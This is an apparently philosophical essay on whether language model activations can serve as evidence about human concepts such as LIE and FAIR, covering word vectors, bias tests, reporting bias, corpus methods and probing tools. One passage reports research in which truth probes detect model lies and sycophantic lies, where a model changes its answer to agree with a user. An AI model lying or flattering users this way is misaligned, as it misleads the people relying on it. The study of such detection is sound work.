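# Can language model representations count as evidence about human concepts and values?

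## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people. During training, they develop internal patterns of activity that correspond to particular words and ideas, so that one pattern tends to appear when a passage concerns fairness and another when it concerns harm. Interpretability researchers have built tools for finding these patterns, taking them apart and changing them. Because models learn the patterns mostly from human writing, the patterns may carry information about the writers' concepts, including the concepts people use to judge one another. Philosophers have long studied those concepts by reflection, and psychologists by experiment. It is an open question whether the patterns inside language models add evidence of their own, and what exactly they would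 be evidence of.

### Did Ana lie?

Suppose Ana wants a colleague to miss the last train home. She believes it leaves at 10:40 and tells him it leaves at 11:15. But the railway changed the timetable that morning, and the last train now does leave at 11:15. Her statement was true, but she believed it was false and said it to deceive him. Did she lie?

Most philosophers who write about lying would say yes, because they think a person lies whenever she asserts something she believes to be false (the belief view). A minority think the statement must also be false (the falsity view), in which case Ana tried to lie but failed. Philosophers traditionally decide between these views by reflecting on cases like hers. Szutta (2024), in *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?*, does this with six thought experiments, and argues that the belief view is appealing because lying is morally an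 act of will, so it doesn't matter whether the statement turns out to be true.

Two careful people can reflect on how a word is used and disagree. *Experimental Contribution to Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy* (Shurakov, 2025) recalls an apparent dispute of this kind between two mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophers, Gilbert Ryle and J. L. Austin. Ryle held that people ordinarily use "voluntary" and "involuntary" of things someone ought not to have done, such as making a noise. Austin's examples of voluntary acts included joining the army. Both men were native speakers sensitive to how words are used, but neither had a method for showing the other wrong. Other researchers later searched a large collection of written and spoken British English and found support for both, though more for Austin. They also found a use that both men had missed, which marks a movement as automatic.

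When researchers give English-speaking adults stories like Ana's and ask directly whether the speaker lied, roughly seven in ten say yes. But the wording of the question matters a good deal. If people can answer that the speaker *thinks* she lied but did not actually lie, most choose that answer, which seems to support the falsity view. Yet in one experiment, when people who had chosen that answer were asked what they meant, more than half said that the speaker had lied.

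A speaker can also deceive by saying something true that they believe, unlike Ana, who doesn't believe what she says. In one of Shurakov's stories, George has his flatmate sneak peanuts into a dinner guest's meal. The guest asks whether George put any peanuts in, and he truthfully says he didn't. *How the truth can make a great lie* reports three experiments in which people counted misleading truths like this as lies. Ana's case is more useful here because her statement is a lie on the belief view but not on the falsity view.

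Shurakov and three colleagues also gave stories like George's to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in six languages. Its answers correlated strongly with people's, though it judged statements to be lies more often than people did and to be false less often. This method treats the model as another survey participant. A third method examines what the model computes while producing its answer.

### What a language model computes

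A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how such a network learns. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over a corpus of often trillions of words produces a network that predicts text very well. To generate text, the system picks a likely next token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

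To make a prediction, the network first turns each token into a list of numbers, which starts out the same for "bank" in every sentence. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other tokens, so after a few layers the list for "bank" depends on whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, each activation has 8,192 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which activations vary with some concept. If activations for true statements tend to fall towards one end of a line and those for false statements towards the other, researchers call that line a truth direction.

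Prediction training yields a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and is not much use in conversation. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, first on examples of good replies and then on human rankings of its answers that favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This matters for anyone who wants to learn about people, because a post-trained model reflects the preferences of its developers and of the people who ranked its answers, in addition to the human writing that a base model reflects.

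In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a label (here "true" or "false") from a model's internal activations. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the physical world, also worked on others, such as logical truths or facts about Frodo. The researchers then tested statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expects falsehoods after such an instruction, the researchers counted the true statements as lies. The ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55 on these statements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every one of them.

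Post-training also made probes for factual truth worse at spotting sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions.

None of this shows whether Ana lied, because the researchers decided that a true statement from a pretend liar is a lie, and a probe trained on their labels learns that decision. Two other papers also settle cases like Ana's by definition. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for AI systems, instructs a grading model that a statement can be a lie even if it is true, as long as the assistant believed it was false. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) has a category, the "erroneous lie", for dishonest statements that turn out to be true. These definitions are sensible for people who build detectors or logics,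 but they assume the answer. To provide evidence about Ana's case, a study would have to leave cases like hers out of the training data and then see where they fall in the model's activations.

### Three things the evidence could be about

People need concepts to sort things, remember them and reason about them, but there is less agreement about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* gives three main options: mental representations, which is the default view in cognitive science; abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them; and abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. *Varieties of Conceptual Analysis* (Kölbel, 2021) notes that on almost all accounts, a thinker can possess a concept, employ it in a thought, and apply it correctly or incorrectly. A working definition close to this minimum is that a concept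 is what a person uses to sort cases and draw inferences. Capitals distinguish a concept from the word for it, so LIE is the concept that the word "lie" expresses. A *value concept* is one that people use to evaluate, such as FAIR, HARM or LOYALTY.

*Conceptual analysis* is the attempt to say what falls under a concept and why, tested against cases. Traditionally the goal was a definition, such as BACHELOR as unmarried man. Attempts to find such definitions have a poor track record. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement since. Psychologists also found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others (apples are more typical fruit than plums, and people classify them faster), which a strict definition doesn't explain. One response is that many concepts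 are clusters of features, and a case falls under the concept if it has enough of them. If LIE is like that, falsity could be typical of lies without being required, and Ana's statement would be an atypical lie.

Kölbel describes a dilemma for conceptual analysis. If analysts study the concepts people actually use, they are doing psychology or sociology, and armchair reflection is an odd method for that. If they instead fix a concept by definition, their conclusions follow by reasoning alone but may have nothing to do with the concept that raised the question. Kölbel responds by allowing several kinds of conceptual analysis, some empirical and some not. Anyone using evidence from language models should therefore say which target the evidence is about, because people confuse three different ones.

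One of these is *public word use*, meaning which statements English speakers call lies, in print and in conversation. Kölbel notes that many philosophers move from concepts to word meanings without saying so. The words people use can easily differ from the concepts they apply. For example, someone may classify a colleague's remark as a lie but never call it one, out of tact or fear of a lawsuit.

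Another target is *what is in people's heads*. This may be a personal concept, which one individual relies on when she decides about Ana, or a shared one, which Kölbel suggests we can think of as a class of personal concepts that resemble one another. Whether people's concepts of lying are similar enough to form an interesting class is an empirical question, and surveys that split seventy to thirty are a reason to ask it.

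The *ideal concept* is the one we ought to have. Astronomers were revising a concept, not reporting how people used the word, when they added the condition that a planet must dominate its neighbourhood gravitationally. Someone could similarly argue that courts, or friends, would do better with a concept of lying that ignores whether the statement was false, whatever people now think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes projects that revise concepts to serve a purpose such as social equality. Data about present usage can't settle such proposals, but it is still relevant because, as Shurakov argues, following Herman Cappelen and Matthew McKeever, a reviser has to start from the ordinary concept, and the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to abandon it.

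### Instrument or concept user

A model can play two roles in this investigation. One is as an *instrument* that records regularities in human text and makes them easier to measure. An instrument need not understand what it measures, just as a barometer doesn't understand weather. The strict sense of "language model" given in Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) fits this role. In that sense, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and so a model of how words are distributed in human language. The chatbot is a larger system built around it.

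*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses using models to learn about the world beyond them. Its main caution, which also applies here, is that a model may predict its data by a different process from the one that produced the data. A mechanism found inside a model is therefore, at first, a source of hypotheses about the outside world. Those hypotheses have to be tested with other evidence, such as behavioural experiments, new data or measurements that don't rely on the model.

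Alternatively, the model can be a second *concept user*, with its own way of sorting cases and drawing inferences, which we compare with ours much as an anthropologist compares two communities. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports this reading. The study derived representations of thousands of everyday object concepts from language models, used them to predict human judgments, and concluded that training on prediction alone can produce human-like conceptual representations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious. It discusses the roughly 34 million features that Anthropic extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as sums of items from a learned dictionary. Many of these features may well correspond to concepts, such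 as RWANDA. Others do not clearly correspond to concepts in the philosopher's sense, and some may be closer to whole propositions.

Even if training rewarded a model only for predicting tokens, it wouldn't follow that predicting tokens is all the model does. Rejecting the concept-user role on those grounds commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. The argument also ignores post-training. Its failure doesn't show that models do use concepts, however.

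What a mismatch means depends on the model's role. Suppose the activations place Ana's statement among the honest ones, while seven people in ten call it a lie. If we are using the model as an instrument to measure people's concept, the mismatch is probably a measurement error, and we should look for its source. If we are studying the model as a concept user, the mismatch may be a real difference between its concept and people's, which we would want to know about before relying on the model to flag dishonesty.

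### What makes a finding evidence

A finding is evidence for one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more likely to turn up if the first is true than if the second is. The standard way to write this is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. The prior odds are how much more probable someone takes $H_1$ to be than $H_2$ before the finding $E$ comes in, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

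Let $H_1$ be that the shared concept LIE among English speakers follows the belief view, and $H_2$ that it follows the falsity view. Suppose researchers train a probe only on ordinary lies and ordinary honest statements, then apply it to statements like Ana's, and it classifies them as lies. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that this result had a probability of 0.8 under $H_1$ and 0.2 under $H_2$. The second probability isn't zero because the probe might have learned to detect something else that ordinary lies share, such as a hostile tone. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Someone who began at even odds should now favor $H_1$ by four to one, a probability of 80%, and someone who began at four to one against $H_1$ should now be at even odds.

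The same probe also separates ordinary lies from ordinary honest statements with 95% accuracy. In an ordinary lie, the speaker believes the statement is false and it *is* false, so both views sort these cases identically and predict that the probe will succeed. If the result had a probability of 0.9 on either view, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and nobody should change their confidence in either view. The researchers have learned only that their probe works. The same goes for a probe trained on labels of the *Did you lie?* sort. It was trained to class Ana as a liar, so it will do so more or less regardless of what English speakers think.

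If survey results are already available, the relevant ratio is the probability of the model finding given *those results and* $H_1$, divided by its probability given those results and $H_2$. A model trained on people's writing is not independent evidence of what people think, so the ratios for the survey and the model finding cannot simply be multiplied as if the two were independent. The training data may even include the test items. Millière and Buckner warn that benchmark items often appear in training data, and philosophers' stories about lying are on the open web along with the verdicts.

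### The argument in five premises

The case for treating the inside of a language model as evidence about human concepts can be put as five premises:

1. Human text preserves traces of human concepts.
2. Training captures those traces, and researchers' tools read them out of the model without imposing them.
3. The structure that results resembles the structure of human concepts.
4. This holds for value concepts too, and not only for concepts such as DOG or CHAIR.
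5. Facts of this kind bear on conceptual analysis.

Someone who doubts one of the first four can still use the evidence, but with a smaller likelihood ratio. In the invented example, suppose there is only an even chance that the probe tracks anything connected with people's concept of lying. Suppose also that if it tracks something unrelated, it would place Ana with the liars half the time on either view. The probability of the finding is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on the belief view and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 on the falsity view. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9, and a person who started at even odds ends at 65% rather than 80%. As confidence in the chain drops towards zero, the ratio drops towards 1.

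Premise 2 joins two claims that can fail separately. Training might miss something in the text, or capture it in a form the tools distort. The tools might also find structure that someone put there, as with the labels for lying. A successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Millière and Buckner point out that showing the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as erasing it and seeing what the model can no longer do.

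Premise 4 is separate because success with object concepts may not carry over to value concepts. People largely agree about what a chair is and can check by looking, but they argue about what is fair, often in writing, and sometimes use the word to win the argument. Premise 5 depends on which concept the analysis targets. Facts about what people share bear fairly directly on an analysis of the shared concept, but applying them to the ideal concept requires a further argument about what the concept is for.

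The two roles also need different premises. Researchers can find out whether an AI system's concept of harm matches ours by directly comparing how the system and people sort cases. That comparison would be worth making even if Premise 1 were false, because it doesn't matter whether the system got its concept from text or somewhere else. The instrument role does need Premise 1, because neither training nor any tool can recover from text what people never put there.

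## What human concepts leave behind in text

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed a version of Premise 1, now called the *distributional hypothesis*. It holds that the more similar two words are in meaning, the more similar the contexts in which they occur. Firth wrote, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". This idea led to *distributional semantics*, the study of meaning through the contexts in which words occur, and language models grew out of that field.

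The hypothesis has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, which is all Premise 1 needs, people's concepts affect which words they put together, so a record of the words carries information about the concepts. On the strong reading, a word's meaning consists in its pattern of use. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) explore the strong reading in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. They acknowledge that meaning may instead come first and shape use, in which case building a model from text is a kind of reverse engineering. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* reports that cognitive scientists have proposed that the mind itself organises meaning by context, so text may also influence concepts.

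### From counts to vectors

The simplest way to apply the hypothesis is to go through a large body of text, or corpus, and count how often each word appears near each other word, say within ten words on either side. Grindrod and colleagues illustrate this with a toy table:

| | "bark" | "paws" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 77 | 50 | 3 |
| "cat" | 4 | 48 | 2 |
| "bird" | 10 | 0 | 47 |

Each row is a *word vector*, a list of numbers that places the word at a point in space. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between them. To calculate it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

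$$\cos(\text{dog},\text{cat}) = \frac{77\times 4 + 50\times 48 + 3\times 2}{\sqrt{77^2+50^2+3^2}\;\sqrt{4^2+48^2+2^2}} = \frac{2714}{91.9 \times 48.2} \approx 0.61$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. "Cat" and "bird" score 0.06, while "dog" and "bird" score 0.21, mostly because "dog" and "bird" both occur near "bark". This kind of count doesn't distinguish a dog's bark from a tree's.

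The result depends heavily on which columns the table includes. Removing "bark" raises the similarity of "dog" and "cat" from 0.61 to almost exactly 1. A real table has thousands of columns, so no single one matters this much, but whoever builds the table still has to decide what counts as "near" and whether to keep words such as "the".

From about 2013, researchers increasingly replaced counting with prediction. Word2vec, then the best-known program, trains a small neural network to predict a missing word from its neighbours, then uses the network's connection weights (typically a few hundred numbers per word) as the vectors. These vectors are *static*, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model's activations depend on context. But Grindrod and colleagues argue that today's models are still fundamentally based on the distributional idea. Static vectors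 are therefore a good test of Premise 1, because they are built only from information about which words occur near each other.

### What researchers found in static vectors

A cosine gives one overall similarity, whereas people compare things in particular respects. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are a lot more dangerous. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested whether word vectors contain these separate comparisons. Their method, *semantic projection*, subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large". The difference is a direction in the space, and the position of each animal along it serves as an estimate of the animal's size:

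$$\text{size}(\text{horse}) = \overrightarrow{\text{horse}} \cdot \left(\overrightarrow{\text{large}} - \overrightarrow{\text{small}}\right)$$

The researchers used three words for each end of the scale and averaged the nine differences, to make the direction less dependent on one pair of words. They tried the method on nine categories, including animals, clothing, cities and first names, and 17 features, such as size, danger, cost and gender. Not every feature suits every category, so they used 52 pairings. For each pairing, 25 people rated the items online.

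The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, so the projections accounted for about 22% of the variation in the ratings. Allowing for noise in the ratings raised the correlation to 0.52. Results varied a lot. Projection ordered first names by gender almost as people did (0.94), but its ordering of cities by cost correlated slightly negatively with theirs (−0.15). Disagreement among the raters explained only a small part of these differences in correlation.

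A few extreme items could have produced the correlations, since "huge" presumably often occurs near "whale". Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, an earlier version of the study, checked this by removing the ten most extreme items from each pairing that had given a significant result. The median correlation in those pairings fell from 0.62 to 0.50, and the raters' agreement with one another fell by about as much. The researchers also recovered ratings of danger, which is close to the value concept HARM, in every category they paired it with, but recovered ratings of intelligence only in some.

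These correlations are strong evidence for Premise 1 for everyday objects, because they would have been near zero if text preserved nothing of what people think about size or danger. But they also depended on the researchers' choice of opposites. With only one end of a scale, such as the words for "large", the median correlation dropped to 0.06. "Small" is the obvious opposite of "large", but the opposite of "loyal" might be "disloyal", "treacherous" or "independent", and each would give a different scale.

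In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, looked for something people are less willing to report. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories, on the assumption that they are faster when the pairing matches an association they already have. The researchers' version, the Word Embedding Association Test, replaces reaction times with cosines. For a target word $w$ and two lists of attribute words $A$ and $B$, it computes

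$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "executive" has an average cosine of 0.40 with a list of male words and 0.28 with a list of female words, so its score is the difference, 0.12, while "home" scores −0.08. The test compares the scores of a whole list of career words with those of a whole list of family words, then repeatedly reshuffles the words between the two lists to see how often chance alone would produce as large a gap.

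Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors from a standard corpus of web text and reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) gives the example that career words were closer to male names and family words closer to female ones.

It is less clear what such a gap measures. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes opinions people hold openly with associations they may not know they have. The gap might also reflect facts about the world, because accurate newspaper reports on a mostly male group of executives would produce it too. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds that such studies usually rely on short word lists and often have no neutral words for comparison. Associations also differ from concepts, since someone can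 associate women with family and still apply FAMILY to the same households as everyone else.

### Meaning without the world

Word vectors relate words only to other words. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, explain why this bothers many cognitive scientists. If all you know about "cat" is that the closest words to it are "cats", "dog" and "kitten", you can look up "cats", but you will find "felines", "pets" and "cat" again. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the "symbol merry-go-round". His *grounding objection* is that symbols need some connection to things outside the system, such as perception, before they mean anything. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 by imagining an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people's conversation, and that might use "coconut" perfectly but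 still be unable to pick out a coconut.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument assumes that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out. Their alternative is *conceptual role* theory, on which a concept gets its content mainly from its relations to other concepts. For example, a postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. You can recognise all of these as stamps, including the ones you had never considered, because you know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Many other concepts have no object to point at. Piantadosi and Hill give "justice" and "wit" as examples. A treaty is another, since it stays in force even if the paper it is written on burns.

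They also explain how a system could learn such roles from text. People's concepts affect what they write, much as gravity affects the moon's movements. Physicists can infer a theory of gravity from those movements, and a system could similarly infer the roles of concepts from text. A system that assigns high probability to the statement that people put postage stamps on letters to have them delivered has learned part of the role of the concept "postage stamp".

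Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and accept that models trained on images as well as text match human judgments better. Text-only models have measurable gaps in sensory knowledge, but language can replace more perception than one might expect. The 2018 paper by Grand and colleagues cites evidence that people blind from birth know which colours are similar and how "look" differs from "glance". They have other senses and live among people who see, so this shows only that they didn't need vision to learn these things.

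Text leaves out less of a value concept than it does of COCONUT, since nobody learns JUSTICE by having a sample pointed out to them. But text leaves out more than perception. A child who gets the smaller slice of cake feels cheated and complains, and this is probably part of how she acquires the concept UNFAIR. Piantadosi and Hill themselves list the goals and desires behind people's use of words among the things models lack. A text can contain the inference from "that was unfair" to "she is owed something" without containing anything that would motivate a reader to give it to her. This doesn't matter much if the model is used only as an instrument, because a record of how people sort cases doesn't need motives. It matters more if we are asking whether the model is a second concept user whose concept of fairness is like ours.

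Contreras Kallens and Christiansen argue that distributional models capture the shared patterns of use that let speakers understand one another, and that people wrongly expect them to be models of an individual's mind. They compare these models to a theory of aerodynamics, which could help someone work out how a mysterious flying machine stays up even though it isn't a theory of that machine. If they are right, evidence from text bears most directly on public word use. Inferring what is in people's heads takes a further step, which is safest for people whose experience of language resembles the corpus.

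### If one word changes, do they all?

*Holism* is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, so changing one word's meaning should change the others too. The usual argument against it is the *instability objection*. No two people have quite the same vocabulary or use every word alike, so on a strict holism they would mean something different by every word, and it would be a mystery how they communicate. There would also be no shared concept of fairness for researchers to study.

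Grindrod and colleagues answer that the objection confuses two kinds of change. The first is a change in a word's absolute position in the space, which hardly matters, because rotating the whole space would leave every similarity the same. The second is a change in which words are close to each other. To test how much of this second kind occurs, they built word vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long, and then added a Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words.

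Adding the story changed every reported cosine similarity, as the objection predicts. Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway only three. The word's similarity to "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nearest neighbours and their order stayed the same. Stein uses "glass" only twice, but Hemingway, whose story is set in a café, uses it five times, and its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

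The pattern held at a larger scale. The researchers trained Word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia and then added the 21 million words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The neighbours of "atomism", which is rare in Wikipedia, changed noticeably, while those of "can" barely changed. So relations between common words are stable, and a shift in a rarer word often reflects a real difference in use. A critic can still ask how similar two people's meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues reply that success may come in degrees, or that researchers could find the threshold by observing when people complain of being misunderstood.

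This answers the instability objection fairly well, but neighbour lists can be stable and still miss the distinctions that conceptual analysts care about. In the Wikipedia vectors, the words closest to "can" include "must" (0.89) and "should" (0.86), though in ethics it matters a great deal whether someone can do a thing or must. In the Stein vectors, "know" is very close to "think" (0.93), although the literature since Gettier is about what separates knowing something from merely thinking it. A language model that uses the full sentence can draw these distinctions much better. But researchers who report that a value word has stable neighbours haven't yet shown that they have found the concept's boundaries.

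### What people don't write down

The evidence so far comes from what text contains, but text is a very selective record because people write down what seems worth saying. People rarely post that a colleague told them the right time for the last train. This *reporting bias* makes lies look much more common than they are, and it distorts the record of cases like Ana's even more. Her statement turned out to be true, so her colleague caught his train, never learned that she had tried to deceive him, and had nothing to write about.

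Suppose one lie in twenty is accidentally true in this way. Suppose also that people discover and write about one in ten of the lies that are false, but only one in five hundred of the lies that happen to be true. Then the accidentally true ones make up

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.002}{0.05 \times 0.002 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx \frac{1}{950}$$

of the lies in the written record, instead of one in twenty. The numbers are invented, but the filter probably works in this direction. It removes exactly the cases on which the belief view and the falsity view disagree. Many of the cases that remain will come from philosophers, so a model trained on this text might class Ana as a liar because most philosophers do.

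Some groups also write far more than others. In a table of counts, the vector for "fair" is the sum of every writer's counts, so a group that writes nine times as much as another has nine times the weight. Suppose this group puts "equal" near "fair" in 10% of its uses, and the other group does so in 50%. The pooled figure is 14%, which is close to the first group's rate but far from the second's. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen point out that current language models resemble American English speakers in particular because of their training data. A "shared human concept" found in such a model may mostly belong to people who were online and writing in English.

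Finally, people can talk about a value without holding it. *Similarity in conceptual analysis and concept as proper function* (Chartrand, 2019) discusses an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Haslanger asks her daughter to turn down music with misogynistic lyrics, and the daughter objects. Haslanger then imagines finding that her requests don't match which songs have misogynistic lyrics. She calls the concept she thought she was applying the *manifest* concept, and the one that fits her actual requests the *operative* concept. If she wrote about the episode, her account would probably contain the manifest concept but not the operative one, which would be in a pattern of requests that nobody wrote down.

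Insincerity weakens evidence about people's values more than evidence about their concepts. A politician who calls a tax fair without believing it must still use the word roughly as his listeners do if he wants to persuade them. His speech is therefore reasonable evidence of what his audience counts as fair, even though it is poor evidence of what he values. This inference fails when speakers deliberately stretch a word's meaning, which they have more reason to do with evaluative words such as "fair" than with names for objects such as "chair".

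### Searching a corpus for a concept

Charles Pence, a philosopher of science, spent almost fifteen years building and maintaining a database of about two million journal articles, mostly in biology. He hoped that with enough papers he could find out what biologists mean by words such as "fitness", but in *Textual Analysis and Conceptual Cartography* (2023) he reports that the result disappointed him.

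His main example is "specificity", which in biology concerns how particular a cause is to its effect. He and a colleague used a topic model, a program that treats each article as if someone had written it by drawing words at random from a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the program finds the topics that best fit the articles. Of the 75 topics it produced, six gave a relatively high probability to "specificity". One of them also gave high probabilities to "mouse", "antigen" and "antibody", so it was evidently about immunology.

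Pence already knew before he looked at the topic that specificity in immunology means a lock-and-key fit between an antibody and its target. The articles mostly don't spell this out, because their readers know it too, and some biologists may never have thought about what specificity means. Pence adds that a term can disappear from journals because it has gone out of fashion, with no change in what scientists do.

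He did get a sort of map, and he calls this more modest kind of work *conceptual cartography*. Discussion of specificity grew rapidly between 1940 and 1970, along with molecular biology, and is now most prominent in research on parasites. A philosopher can use the map to decide where to look, but not to determine what the concept is.

Part of Pence's trouble came from using a topic model, which ignores word order and so can't distinguish "she lied although it was true" from "it was true although she lied". Language models can distinguish them, but better tools won't supply what specialists leave unsaid. A corpus that included textbooks and lecture notes, where specialists explain things to beginners, might supply some of it.

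Chartrand is more hopeful about corpora, partly because he looks for something different in them. A concept can organise a passage that never names it, as when parents argue about whose turn it is to choose the film and nobody says "fair". So he wants researchers to detect the concept itself and to check their programs against human readers who mark the passages where it is present. To decide whether two passages involve the same concept, Chartrand asks whether it serves the same purpose in both. One person may think of water as H₂O and another as the clear liquid that quenches thirst, but he counts this as one concept because they use it for the same purposes. By this test, people who think fairness means equal shares and people who think it means reward for effort may share the concept FAIR and disagree about what satisfies it, even if their word vectors differ.

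In Chartrand's procedure, a philosopher first decides the purpose of the analysis, because describing a concept requires different evidence from improving it, which is the aim of conceptual engineering. She then chooses a corpus that represents the community whose concept she is studying. To study an ordinary concept, Chartrand avoids texts by philosophers, whose intuitions often differ from other people's. Next she separates associations that belong to the concept from accidents of the corpus. In news articles from the summer of 2018, STADIUM would seem closely tied to RUSSIA because Russia was hosting the football World Cup. After that, she proposes an account of the concept and tests it against the passages.

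He also points out that people's answers to philosophers' surveys about cases like Ana's are linguistic behaviour too, and that we should question the survey if nothing like those answers could ever turn up in ordinary speech or writing. But much of the existing corpus work falls short of his standards. Chartrand (2022), in *Modeling and Corpus Methods in Experimental Philosophy*, reviewed studies of this kind and found that most made no comparison that could rule out other explanations, and that slightly fewer than half used statistical tests to rule out chance. A corpus study of LIE would at least have to compare insincere statements that turned out false with ones that turned out true. People rarely write about the true ones, so the researcher would probably have to ask people about them.

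## When an activation pattern represents a concept

Suppose that text preserves people's concept of lying and that training captures it. A researcher who inspects the model's activations will still see only long lists of numbers, with no label marking the concept. She needs a tool to find it, and Premise 2 fails if the tool creates the structure it seems to reveal. Researchers mostly use four tools: the difference of means, the linear probe, the sparse autoencoder and steering.

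### Four tools

The *difference of means* needs two groups of labelled examples. A researcher runs lies and honest statements through the model, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{lie}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{lies}} \mathbf{a}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{honest}}}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{honest}} \mathbf{a}_j$$

In a hypothetical model with only two numbers per activation, three lies have the activations (4, 3), (6, 1) and (5, 5), which average (5, 3). Three honest statements have (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 4), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives the direction (3, 1). Multiplying a statement's activation by the direction entry by entry and adding the results gives its score. The average lie scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 18 and the average honest statement scores 8, so the natural boundary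 is halfway between them, at 13. All six statements fall on the correct side. If Ana's statement has the activation (3, 5), it scores 14 and is classified as a lie.

But the second number might track how hostile a statement is. If so, hostility became part of the direction because the lies in this sample happen to be slightly more hostile than the honest statements, and Ana would have been classified as honest if hostility had been left out. A difference of means contains every average difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to lying.

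A *linear probe* also needs labels, but it searches for whichever direction sorts the examples best. It turns an activation into a probability,

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b)}}$$

and training adjusts the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. In the example, many choices fit. A probe with $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ and $b = -3.5$ ignores hostility, sorts all six statements correctly, and gives Ana's statement only a 38% probability of being a lie. Which of the successful directions comes out of training depends on details such as how heavily the procedure penalises large weights.

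A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write it as two steps:

$$\mathbf{f} = \tau\big(W_e(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The first step turns the activation into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$, in which the function $\tau$ sets most entries to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation by adding up directions from a dictionary, the columns of $W_d$, in the amounts listed in $\mathbf{f}$. The $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets. In a common version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the sum of the amounts in $\mathbf{f}$, $\lVert \mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and a person or another language model names it by looking at the texts that activate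 it most.

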